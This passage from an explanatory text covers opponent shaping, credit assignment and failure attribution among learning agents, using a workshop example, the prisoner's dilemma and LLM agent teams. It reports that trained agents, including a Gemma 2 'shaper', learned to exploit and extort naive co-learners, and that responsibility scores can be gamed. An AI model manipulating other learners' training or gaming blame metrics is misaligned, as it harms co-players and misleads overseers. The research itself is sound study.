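| | A's average cost | B's average cost | Parts shipped defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responds to B's current policy | 0.4125 | 0.169 | 7.5% |
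| A works carefully in every third batch | 0.41 | 0.136 | 7.3% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.4375 | 0.15 | 5.2% |

Neither pattern resembles the equilibrium. When A responds to B's current policy, A works fast on 75% of parts, close to the equilibrium figure of 78%, but B makes full inspections only on A's careful batches, where they do the least good. Raising the fine to 1.05 does not change this cycle, so its learning-path effect is zero, compared with +1.7 points in the equilibrium calculation. Tsebelis's claim that his equilibrium also holds for players who merely learn can therefore be true only of some learning rules.

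### The additional term in the gradient

AI researchers have turned this kind of foresight into a learning rule. Many artificial agents learn by gradient ascent. An agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the gradient measures how much the agent's expected payoff would change if each parameter rose slightly. The agent repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff. An agent that treats the other agents' policies as fixed while doing this is called a naive learner.

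Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule, LOLA, in which an agent also counts its effect on the other agent's next update. Suppose agent 1 has one parameter, x, and agent 2 has one parameter, y. Their expected payoffs are V₁(x, y) and V₂(x, y). The derivation has three steps:

1. Agent 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η, so its next update is Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y.
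2. Agent 1 wants a high payoff after that update. For a small update, this payoff is approximately V₁ + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y.
3. Δy itself depends on x, because x affects what agent 2 finds profitable. Differentiating with respect to x gives:

- LOLA gradient = ∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

A naive learner uses only the first term. The additional term is the product of agent 2's learning rate, how much agent 2's parameter affects V₁, and how much agent 1's parameter changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂V₁/∂y as a constant in the third step, which omits another term.

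For example, let V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy, with x = y = 1 and η = 0.5. The naive gradient is 1, so a naive agent 1 would raise x. But a higher x makes agent 2 lower y faster, and the additional term is 0.5 × 1 × (−1) = −0.5. The LOLA gradient is therefore 0.5.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in the iterated (repeated) prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 in a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

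After 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, because nobody had programmed tit-for-tat into the agents. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, the average for LOLA pairs fell to −1.17.

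A separate comparison of pairings shows what happens when only one agent changes its learning rule:

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

When the first agent switches to LOLA, its own average rises by 0.71 and its naive co-player's average rises by 0.45. This is a learning-path effect, because the co-player's learning rule stays the same while its policy changes. The figures describe play at the end of training, so they leave out what either agent gained or lost earlier.

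### Own learning and peer learning

LOLA looks one update ahead and ignores the fact that agent 1 will also update. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived the gradient for a chain of updates by every agent. In their method, Meta-MAPG, it has three parts:

- the current-policy term, for how the agent's parameters affect the games it plays now;
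- the own-learning term, for how they affect the agent's own later policies;
- the peer-learning term, for how they affect the co-players' later policies.

The payoffs xy and −xy come from one of their examples, and a single update by both agents is enough to show why the peer-learning term matters. Starting from x = y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5, agent 1 moves to x = 1.5 and agent 2 to y = 0.5, so agent 1's payoff after the update is 0.75. If agent 1 had started with a slightly higher x, there would be two consequences:

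- Its own updated parameter would be higher by the same amount. Each unit of this is worth 0.5, the updated value of y.
- Agent 2's updated parameter would be lower by half that amount. Each unit of this is worth 1.5, the updated value of x, so the loss is 0.75 per unit of the original increase.

The total is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so agent 1 should start with a lower x. An agent that ignored its effect on agent 2's learning would count only the +0.5 and raise x. If it kept doing this, it would end up starting from x = 2, where its payoff after the update is 0. The best starting point is x = 0.75, with a payoff of 0.78. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of this game, an earlier method without the peer-learning term also made the agent's results worse as training went on.

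They also trained agents for the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a varied population of co-players, then let each agent play a new co-player while both kept learning. Over the series of updates, the Meta-MAPG agent earned a total reward of 13.77, compared with 6.13 for the method without the peer-learning term. When the new co-players were unlike those in training, the gap narrowed to 11.12 against 7.60. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first, then took advantage of its co-player once the co-player had learned to cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost slightly before the first two updates and won more later, so a measurement that stopped after two updates would have shown a disadvantage instead of an advantage.

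The peer-learning term made little difference in a task where two agents jointly control the legs of a simulated running animal and share one reward. Kim and colleagues explain that the co-player was already learning to do what benefited both agents, which left little to influence.

### Longer horizons

A method that looks only a few updates ahead can miss benefits that arrive later. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) instead maximise the agent's average reward over an unlimited future, with the co-players' learning rules held fixed. In one test, two players want to attend the same concert, but the agent prefers Bach and the other player prefers Stravinsky. The other player learns by keeping a running estimate of what each choice earns. The agent trained for the long run kept choosing Bach, earning nothing until the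 other player's estimate for Stravinsky had fallen far enough that they switched to Bach. From then on, the agent earned the highest reward in every round. An agent that discounted future rewards often settled for Stravinsky.

The long-run average is useful for measuring where learning ends up. It gives no weight to temporary losses, so it is a poor measure of what happens over any limited period. In the workshop, the long-run average effect of A's switch is −0.02 whether B takes 15 batches to react or 15,000.

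An agent that looks only a few updates ahead can still have a lasting effect. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) treats Meta-MAPG as a possible way to steer learners into the region from which ordinary learning leads to a better equilibrium. If this works, the influence only has to last until the learners enter that region.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the co-player's learning process as part of the environment. The agent updates its own policy only after a long series of games, during which a naive co-player updates many times. As long as the co-player's learning rule stays the same, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It can learn from experience how to influence the co-player, without access to the co-player's parameters.

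Their method also corrects an error that is easy to make when measuring influence. A learner usually plays many games in parallel and updates on all of them at once. In a batch of 100 games, one action in one game shifts the update by only about a hundredth as much as it would if that game were played alone, but the new policy then applies to all 100 games that follow. An analyst who tracks only the game in which the action took place would miss 99% of the action's influence through learning.

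In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to extort naive learners. An extortionate policy makes cooperation the naive learner's most profitable response but gives the extorter the larger share of the gains. When two extorters then trained against each other, both learned to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate in mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because no agent saw the others update their policies during a series of games, so none could discover that its behaviour affected what others learned.

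The kind of influence an agent has can therefore depend on its co-player, so a measurement made on a naive learner may not apply to a more sophisticated one. Exploitation also does not always leave the co-player worse off. In a second game, two players must keep a river clean for apples to grow. The naive learners did more than their share of the cleaning, yet they earned more than naive learners paired with agents trained by other methods.

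### Language models that adapt in context or in their weights

A language model can adapt to a co-player without training, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. It can also adapt through training, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Measuring influence requires a different calculation for each kind of adaptation.

| | Adaptation in context | Adaptation in weights |
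|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | The model's parameters |
| How long it lasts | Until the text drops out of the context | Until further training reverses it |
| What the analyst copies | The weights and the conversation so far | Also the training data and the state of the training algorithm |
| Effect to compute | Fixed-policy effect | Learning-path effect |

Whether an effect counts as fixed-policy depends partly on how the analyst defines the policy. In the workshop, B's estimate and threshold together form one unchanging rule that takes the record of all past batches as input. Under that definition, the whole 75-batch calculation is a fixed-policy effect. The numbers are the same under either definition, provided the analyst replays the full record and does not reset B's estimate before each batch.

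Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that an agent with frozen weights can still be influenced. They used small sequence models (not language models) that choose each move from the history of the game. They first trained a model against randomly chosen simple policies until it could work out within a 100-round game which policy it faced and respond well. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting the way it adapted during each game.

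When two extortionate agents trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation within games, and weight updates then reinforced this cooperation. Agents that played half their games against simple policies and half against other learners also ended up cooperating. The agents defected when the researchers told them at the start who their opponent was, or removed the simple policies. Adaptation in context therefore seems to have been necessary for cooperation here, though the experiments cover only one game.

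In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as they played games with each other. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated its weights only after five consecutive games and received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

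| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough early on to keep its co-player cooperating, then gradually defected more. The co-player earned 0.10 per round, when it could have earned at least 1.00 by always defecting. Its policy was therefore far from a best response, and no equilibrium calculation would have predicted its reward. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the same method benefited both.

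The extra information given to the shaper does not explain the results. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a summary of the current game, and this was not enough to produce the effect. The study is narrow because it used a single small model whose only moves were single words or letters in games with two options. Larger models that can negotiate in ordinary language may be harder or easier to influence.

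Language models can also learn to resist exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, drove models from several families towards greedy policies. Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the co-player's learning, instead produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors. These agents remained robust even against opponents that the researchers had trained to exploit them.

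### Seeds, cycles and wrong models of the learner

Averages over seeds can hide differences between runs. In Chicken, two naive learners averaged 2.00 over ten runs, but neither earned close to that in any run. In each run, one player learned to swerve and earned about 1, while the other learned to go straight and earned about 3, and the seed determined which player did which. The shaper lowered its co-player's average by about 1, but this combines a loss of about 2 in runs where the co-player would have gone straight with no loss in runs where it would have swerved anyway. An analyst should therefore show the distribution across seeds as well as the mean.

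Shared seeds do not fully solve this problem. When learning can end in more than one equilibrium, a tiny disturbance may tip a run from one to another, so two runs can end far apart even if the change being tested has no systematic effect. One check is to repeat the comparison with a change that should not matter, such as a different random draw in the first game, and measure how far apart the runs end.

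When policies cycle, the result depends on when it is measured. If A responds to B's current policy in the workshop with fines, an analyst who checked only every fourth batch could find a defect rate of 0% or 10% in shipped parts, depending on the starting batch. The average over a full cycle is 7.5%. Foerster and colleagues saw similar instability in matching pennies, where naive learners never settled on the equilibrium. Kim and colleagues account for cycles by averaging over the number of steps the pattern takes to repeat. They also note that the final pattern generally depends on the agents' initial policies. Noise that fades slowly enough can remove this dependence, but only as time goes to infinity.

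Wrong assumptions about the learner can be more serious. LOLA assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as arrogant, because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA agents can even move away from stable points where they should stay. An agent may also assume the wrong learning rate for its co-player. *LOQA* (2024) describes two of several proposed repairs. COLA removes the inconsistency in the agents' assumptions about each other, and SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

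An agent with the wrong model of its co-player can do worse by looking further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few naive updates ahead, but earned little when they looked many updates ahead, because each then tried to extort the other.

Estimating the learner's parameters from its behaviour adds another source of error. In a game where two agents collect coins and cooperation means taking only those of one's own colour, LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

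An analyst who can copy the actual learner avoids these problems. For people and organisations, the analyst has to guess the learning rule, and past behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose B had seen 100 careful batches before A's switch and gave every past batch equal weight, instead of moving the estimate 10% of the way each time. B would react after 365 fast batches instead of 15, and the total effect would reach zero at batch 1,825 instead of 75. Both rules would have kept B's estimate at 0.10 while A was careful, so the analyst could not use records from that period to work out which rule B followed.

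## Dividing credit and blame for a joint outcome

Suppose A works fast, B inspects only marked parts, and 10% of parts ship defective. The workshop's owner wants to know how much of that 10% is due to A and how much to B. The owner cannot work this out from the effects in the previous sections, because each one measures the result of a single change, and effects calculated for different agents need not add up to the outcome.

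To divide credit and blame for the outcome, the owner needs a reference policy for each agent. Here, A's reference policy is to work carefully and B's is to inspect every part. If both agents followed these policies, they would ship no defective parts. The owner also has to decide what one agent does when the other switches to its reference policy.

### Replacing one agent's action

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards around 2000 to train teams of artificial agents that share a goal. Let z be the agents' joint action, G(z) the team's reward, and cᵢ a default action for agent i. Then:

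- difference reward of agent i = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by cᵢ)

The other agents' actions are the same in both terms. Agent i cannot alter the second term, so an action that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Subtracting that term also removes much of the variation due to the other agents, which makes it easier for agent i to learn whether its own action helped.

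Suppose the workshop team's reward is minus the share of parts that ship defective. If A had been careful and B had inspected the same parts, 2% would have shipped defective, so A's difference reward is −0.08. If A had still been fast but B had inspected every part, no defective parts would have shipped, so B's difference reward is −0.10. The two sum to −0.18, almost twice the team's actual reward of −0.10, because either change alone would have prevented many of the same defects.

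The earlier calculation with B's actions frozen gave an effect of 0.32, not 0.08, because it started from a careful A. The inspections B made in that case would miss most of the parts that A would have spoiled by speeding up. Here B's inspections are the ones it made when A was fast, and they still catch four fifths of the defects that a careful A would make.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a learning method called COMA, which needs no default action. It compares an agent's action with the average over the actions its own policy might have chosen. Let Q(s, u) be the expected total reward after the agents take joint action u in state s, and let πᵢ(u′ᵢ) be the probability that agent i's policy assigns to action u′ᵢ. Then:

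- advantage of agent i = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) × Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′ᵢ), summed over all u′ᵢ

The subtracted sum is the baseline. COMA holds the co-players' actions fixed only for the current step, because Q includes later rewards, which depend on the agents' current policies.

To apply this to the workshop, we can treat B's decision to inspect marked parts as a single action for the day. If A works fast on half of all days, the baseline is −0.06 and a fast day scores −0.04. If A works fast every day, the baseline is −0.10 and a fast day scores 0. That is reasonable for a learning signal, which only has to show whether an action was better or worse than usual. As a measure of blame, however, it would assign none to someone who was always careless.

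### Recomputing the best joint choice

The Clarke pivot rule, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, is for groups that make a joint choice, such as whether to build a bridge. Each agent j reports a value vⱼ(x) for every option x, and the group picks the option x* with the highest total. Agent i then pays for the loss its presence causes the others:

- payment by agent i = (highest possible total of the others' values) − (total of the others' values under x*)

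The first term requires choosing the outcome again as if agent i's wishes did not count. In an auction with bids of 10 and 7, the winner pays 7, because the other bidder would otherwise have won the item. If the analyst held fixed what the other bidder received, which was nothing, the winner would seem to have caused no loss to anyone.

If the workshop has no fines but careful work still costs A 0.35, the cheapest plan for A and B together is for A to work fast and B to inspect everything, at a total cost of 0.15 per part. If A's cost were ignored, the best plan would be for A to work carefully and B to inspect only marked parts, which costs B 0.059. A therefore pays 0.15 − 0.059 = 0.091, which is also the re-optimised effect of A's switch on B's cost. B pays nothing, because A would work fast whether or not B's costs were counted.

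The two calculations agree because only B adapts. In general, the Clarke rule uses the joint choice with the highest total value, which need not be an equilibrium. The payments make it best for every agent to report its values truthfully. They are not meant to divide an outcome, and they need not add up to the damage.

### Dividing the whole outcome

The Shapley value divides the total exactly. Both agents start at their references and return to their actual policies one at a time. Each agent is assigned the amount its return adds to the share of parts shipped defective, averaged over the possible orders.

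If A goes first, A adds nothing, because B is still inspecting everything, and B then adds 0.10. If B goes first, B adds 0.02 and A then adds 0.08. The shares are:

- A: (0 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.04
- B: (0.10 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.06

B's share is larger because full inspection would have prevented every defective shipment, while careful work by A would still have left 2%.

These figures depend heavily on the references. If the owner expects B to inspect only marked parts, the reference outcome is 2%, and A is responsible for the entire increase of 0.08. If the reference for B is no inspection, the reference outcome is 10%, which equals the actual outcome. A's share is then +0.24 and B's is −0.24, so B gets credit for preventing as much damage as A caused.

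We now keep the original references but let any agent not at its reference choose a best response. The payoffs are the same as in the equilibrium section, where A pays a fine of 1 for each defect B finds. The table gives the share of parts shipped defective in each case.

| Agents not at their reference | They keep their actual policies | They best-respond |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 |
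| Only B | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.052 |

When only A is free to choose, B inspects everything, so no defective parts ship at either speed, though A prefers to be careful. When only B is free, B inspects marked parts, and 0.02 of parts ship defective. When both are free, they play the mixed equilibrium, in which 3/58 of parts, or about 0.052, ship defective. A's share is now (0 + 0.032) / 2 = 0.016, and B's is (0.052 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.036.

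The total has fallen from 0.10 to 0.052, and the actual 10% does not appear in the last column because it was not an equilibrium outcome. A's fast work was a best response to B's policy, but B would have saved money by inspecting everything. The best-response calculation therefore divides up the defects that would have occurred if B had adapted, and leaves 0.048 of the actual 0.10 unassigned.

This is a serious defect in a measure of blame, because the shares no longer depend on what the agents did. If the fine had been 1.05, the same conduct would have given A a share of 0.024 and B a share of 0.044. At a fine of 1.10, A would be careful in equilibrium, so A's share would be zero even though A actually worked fast on every part.

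One remedy is to use the actual outcome in the bottom row and let agents re-optimise only when someone else is at a reference. In this example, that restores the shares of 0.04 and 0.06, because the two columns differ only in the bottom row. The owner could also report the missing 0.048 separately, as the result of B's outdated policy. If B learns from each batch, as in the previous section, it might need 15 batches to notice that A is fast. Attribution rules cannot settle the moral question of whether B should have noticed sooner.

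### Dividing an effect among the agents who passed it on

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value for a narrower task. They start from a change to one action and consider only its agent-specific effect, the part that reaches the outcome through the agents' later actions. They then divide this part among the agents who took those actions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replay the case with the alternative action and record every agent's later actions.
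2. For each set S of agents, run the case with the original action. The agents in S take their later actions from step 1 and the others repeat their factual ones. The resulting change in the outcome is E(S).
3. For each agent, average how much it adds to E when it joins the agents already in the set.

With n agents, the formula for step 3 is:

- share of agent j = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [E(S with j) − E(S)], summed over all sets S that do not include j

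The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before j. With a clinician and an AI, the clinician's share is the average of E(clinician) and the difference E(both) − E(AI).

According to a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Invariance: an agent that never adds anything gets zero.
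- Symmetry: two agents that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's share depends only on what it adds, and it cannot fall if the agent adds at least as much to every set.

The number of sets doubles with each additional agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method that still divides the whole effect, and the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of agents.

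The test of this division used the grid world from earlier, where a language model plans and two actors deliver objects. The planner was a pre-trained Llama model that had seen a few examples of the task, and the actors had learned by reinforcement learning to carry out eight simple instructions. When the second actor was made to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the whole agent-specific effect was assigned to that actor. The first actor got zero because it did not react. The planner reacted by sending the second actor to a different delivery point, but it also got zero because it cannot move anything itself.

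The researchers instead changed the planner's instruction to tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The effect on the total reward was the same, and all of that effect was again attributed to the second actor. In both tests, the estimates matched the exact values to within their standard errors.

The division shows which agents' actions carried an effect to the outcome, and these may not be the agents who decided on those actions. An owner who wanted to know whose decision mattered could therefore easily misread these results. In the second test, the researchers changed only the planner's instruction, which the second actor follows. The actor still gets the whole effect because step 1 records its actions after it has received the new instruction, so adding the planner to the set then changes nothing.

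In simulated sepsis care, the clinician's share fell and the AI's share grew as trust in the AI rose. The clinician-specific effect had also fallen as trust rose.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Difference rewards fail when an outcome has more than enough causes. Suppose A and a second worker, D, each put a flaw in the same part, and either flaw is enough to make it defective. Correcting only one flaw would still have left the part defective, so neither worker gets any blame.

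Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern dealt with such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They ask how many other things would have had to be different before the agent's action made the difference. If k is the smallest such number, then:

- degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action has a degree of 0 if it could not have made a difference under any permitted set of changes. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a degree of 1.

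The table shows how much of the defect each rule assigns to A and to D, using a flawless part as the reference.

| Rule | Either flaw is enough | Both flaws are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward (size) | 0 each | 1 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Chockler and Halpern keep the noise and the structural equations the same, except the equations for the variables they deliberately change. If the equations include the agents' policies, any agent they don't intervene on keeps following its old policy.

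In the workshop, 10% of parts shipped defective when A worked fast. For 80% of those parts, careful work by A would have prevented the defect, so A and B each have a degree of 1. The other 20% would have been defective even if A had worked carefully, so A's degree is 0 and B's is 1. The average degrees are therefore 0.8 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying them by the 10% of parts that shipped defective gives the same difference rewards as before, 0.08 and 0.10.

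Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, when B passes an unmarked part believing that A is careful, B's degree of blame for a defective shipment is under 0.03. If B had known that A was fast, B's degree of blame would be 0.20.

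In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic extended this approach to agents who act repeatedly and see only part of the state. They represent the environment and the agents' policies as one structural causal model. The noise and policies stay fixed, so agents whose actions the analyst does not override still respond according to their policies, as in a fixed-policy effect. They found that well-known definitions of a cause can give counterintuitive answers in this setting, and proposed one that accounts more explicitly for how agents' actions depend on each other.

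They also argue that a measure of an agent's responsibility should account for how many of the causes the agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own score. An agent can manipulate the formula above. If A makes one flaw in a part, the action that caused it has a degree of responsibility of 1. If A makes two flaws and either is enough to cause the outcome, each action has a degree of 1/2, so making a second mistake halves the responsibility for the first.

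Dividing agent-specific effects could also make blame more precise. In the failed sepsis treatment from earlier, the clinician could probably have saved the patient by overriding the AI at step 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician may be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond later. They would therefore assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame, which combines the 54.4% of the effect that ran through the patient's condition with the 19.1% that ran through the clinician's own later actions. The remaining 26.5% ran through the AI. Like the earlier percentages, these depend on which of the two decompositions the analyst uses.

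### Finding the decisive error in a team of language models

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers have to work out what to fix from a log of messages. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well automated methods can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and other tools. For each log, a method has to name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

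Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. They hold the steps before the correction fixed, while later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If there are several decisive errors, they count only the earliest.

This differs from all four assumptions about co-players because it has everyone act correctly after the correction, whatever their policies. Read literally, it would make almost any mistake decisive as long as the task could still be completed, and the answer would always be the earliest mistake, even a harmless one. In the workshop, A would get the blame for every defective part that shipped, because B, acting correctly, would have caught any defects left after A slowed down. With B's policy fixed, A would get the blame for 80% of those parts and B for 20%.

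In practice, three experts wrote the labels by reading the logs and looking for the most serious mistake, without rerunning the systems. This took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly judged which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time, and accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero in logs of more than 90 steps. The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures. In the one system with enough logs to check, all three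 identified the agent that most often made the decisive error.

Accuracy has since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map, and judges whether correcting a step would have led to success if the run had continued from there. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and uses handoffs between agents and repeated details, such as numbers, to select the steps that contributed to it. A language model then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline.

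| Method and test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 results, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA, Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| CoLFA, LongRCA (156 steps on average) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The two newer methods used different language models, so their results on Who&When do not show which method is better. Better models explain only part of the progress. When Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read whole logs at once, it found the right step in only 3.4% of the longer logs in Who&When, about the same as the 2025 result. With CoLFA's selection of steps, the figure was 32.8%.

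Both methods work from the recorded log and don't rerun the agents to test whether the suggested correction would have helped. Who&When Pro, a larger dataset, uses experiments to produce its labels. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, the developers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the team then failed. The agents respond to the error under their existing policies, so each label records a fixed-policy effect.

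Such labels have a firmer causal basis, but injected errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. When the same model, GLM-5.2, reads the whole log at once, it finds the right step in 69.7% of Deng and colleagues' sample from Who&When Pro and in 17.9% of the original Who&When logs. Of the 300 runs in the sample, 211 come from systems with a single agent, where attribution is nearly saturated according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also finds cues in Who&When Pro that can help a model guess the label. In another dataset, which mixes both kinds of error, a classifier that saw only one message at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on injected errors and worse on natural ones. The 52.7% on Who&When is therefore a better guide than the 80.3% to how well these methods work on real failures.

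Some methods do regenerate the later messages. *AgenTracer* (2025) used counterfactual replay and error injection to produce training data for a small model, which outperformed much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes several others. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and lets the agents continue. Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, changes that step, and runs the rest repeatedly to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. It seems to measure a fixed-policy effect most directly, but its developer validated it only on two artificial causal models.

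Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure to an earlier step should run this kind of experiment or use a method validated against such experiments. They also warn that a restored run may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the correction. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of an agent. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state all matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

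The differences arose because the saved states did not include the position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed them all. The final scores were the same in all runs and the experiment used no language model, so it does not show how often such errors would lead a developer to blame the wrong agent.

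## Testing measured influence against what happened

Before A switches to fast work, the workshop's owner can predict that 10% of parts will ship defective if B keeps its policy, and none if B hears of the switch and chooses a new one. After the switch, the owner can count the defective parts, but the count may match a prediction for the wrong reason. If 10% ship defective, B may have kept its policy, or it may have started to inspect more parts while A spoiled more than expected. To find out whether a co-player adapted, an analyst needs evidence about its behaviour as well as the outcome.

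Economists have long experience with this problem, because governments want to predict the effects of policies on people who will respond to them.

### Rules estimated under an earlier policy

In the 1970s, economists commonly evaluated policies with models of this form:

- next year's economy = F(this year's economy, government policy, θ, random shocks)

Here θ stands for numbers estimated from past data, such as how much of each extra dollar of income people spend. To compare two policies, economists simulated both with the same θ. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ summarises the decision rules of consumers and firms, who chose those rules to suit the policies of the time. A new policy gives them a reason to choose new rules, so θ will change too. In the workshop's terms, economists computed a fixed-policy effect when the government needed a re-optimised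 one. This objection is now called the Lucas critique.

A good forecasting record does not show what θ would be under a different policy. Lucas pointed out that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted their forecasts to offset recent errors. These habits make sense if θ drifts, and they keep short-term forecasts accurate. An analyst in the workshop could likewise predict every inspection correctly while A was careful, and still be wrong about what B would do once A was fast.

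One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Two economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But governments often use the credit as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects it to end has an additional reason to buy now. Let r be the annual cost of capital (0.14) and d the share of equipment that wears out each year (0.15). Let p be the chance that a credit in force this year will still be in force next year, and q the chance that the government will introduce one next year if there is none now. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want in proportion to:

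- 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

| What firms expect | p | q | Value | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits are rare but permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| A one-year credit after five years without, on average | 0 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.5 times |
| Credits come often and never last | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | About 7 times |

An estimate that treated the credit as permanent could therefore be too low by a factor of 4.5 or more. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a more realistic delay to reduce the factor somewhat. The calculation shows only how large the error could be. Keynesian economists later tested for such shifts in behaviour, and generally looked for other causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

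Lucas also argued that analysts can predict how people will re-optimise only if both groups agree on what the policy is. If a government acts without any announced pattern, he said, neither the models of his day nor any later ones could forecast the result.

### A tuition subsidy with fixed and adjusting wages

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, calculated how much such a response could affect college attendance. Researchers usually estimate the effect of a subsidy by comparing enrolment among people who face different tuition fees. This works for a subsidy to a few students, but a national subsidy would produce more graduates, which would lower their wages relative to other workers' and make college less attractive.

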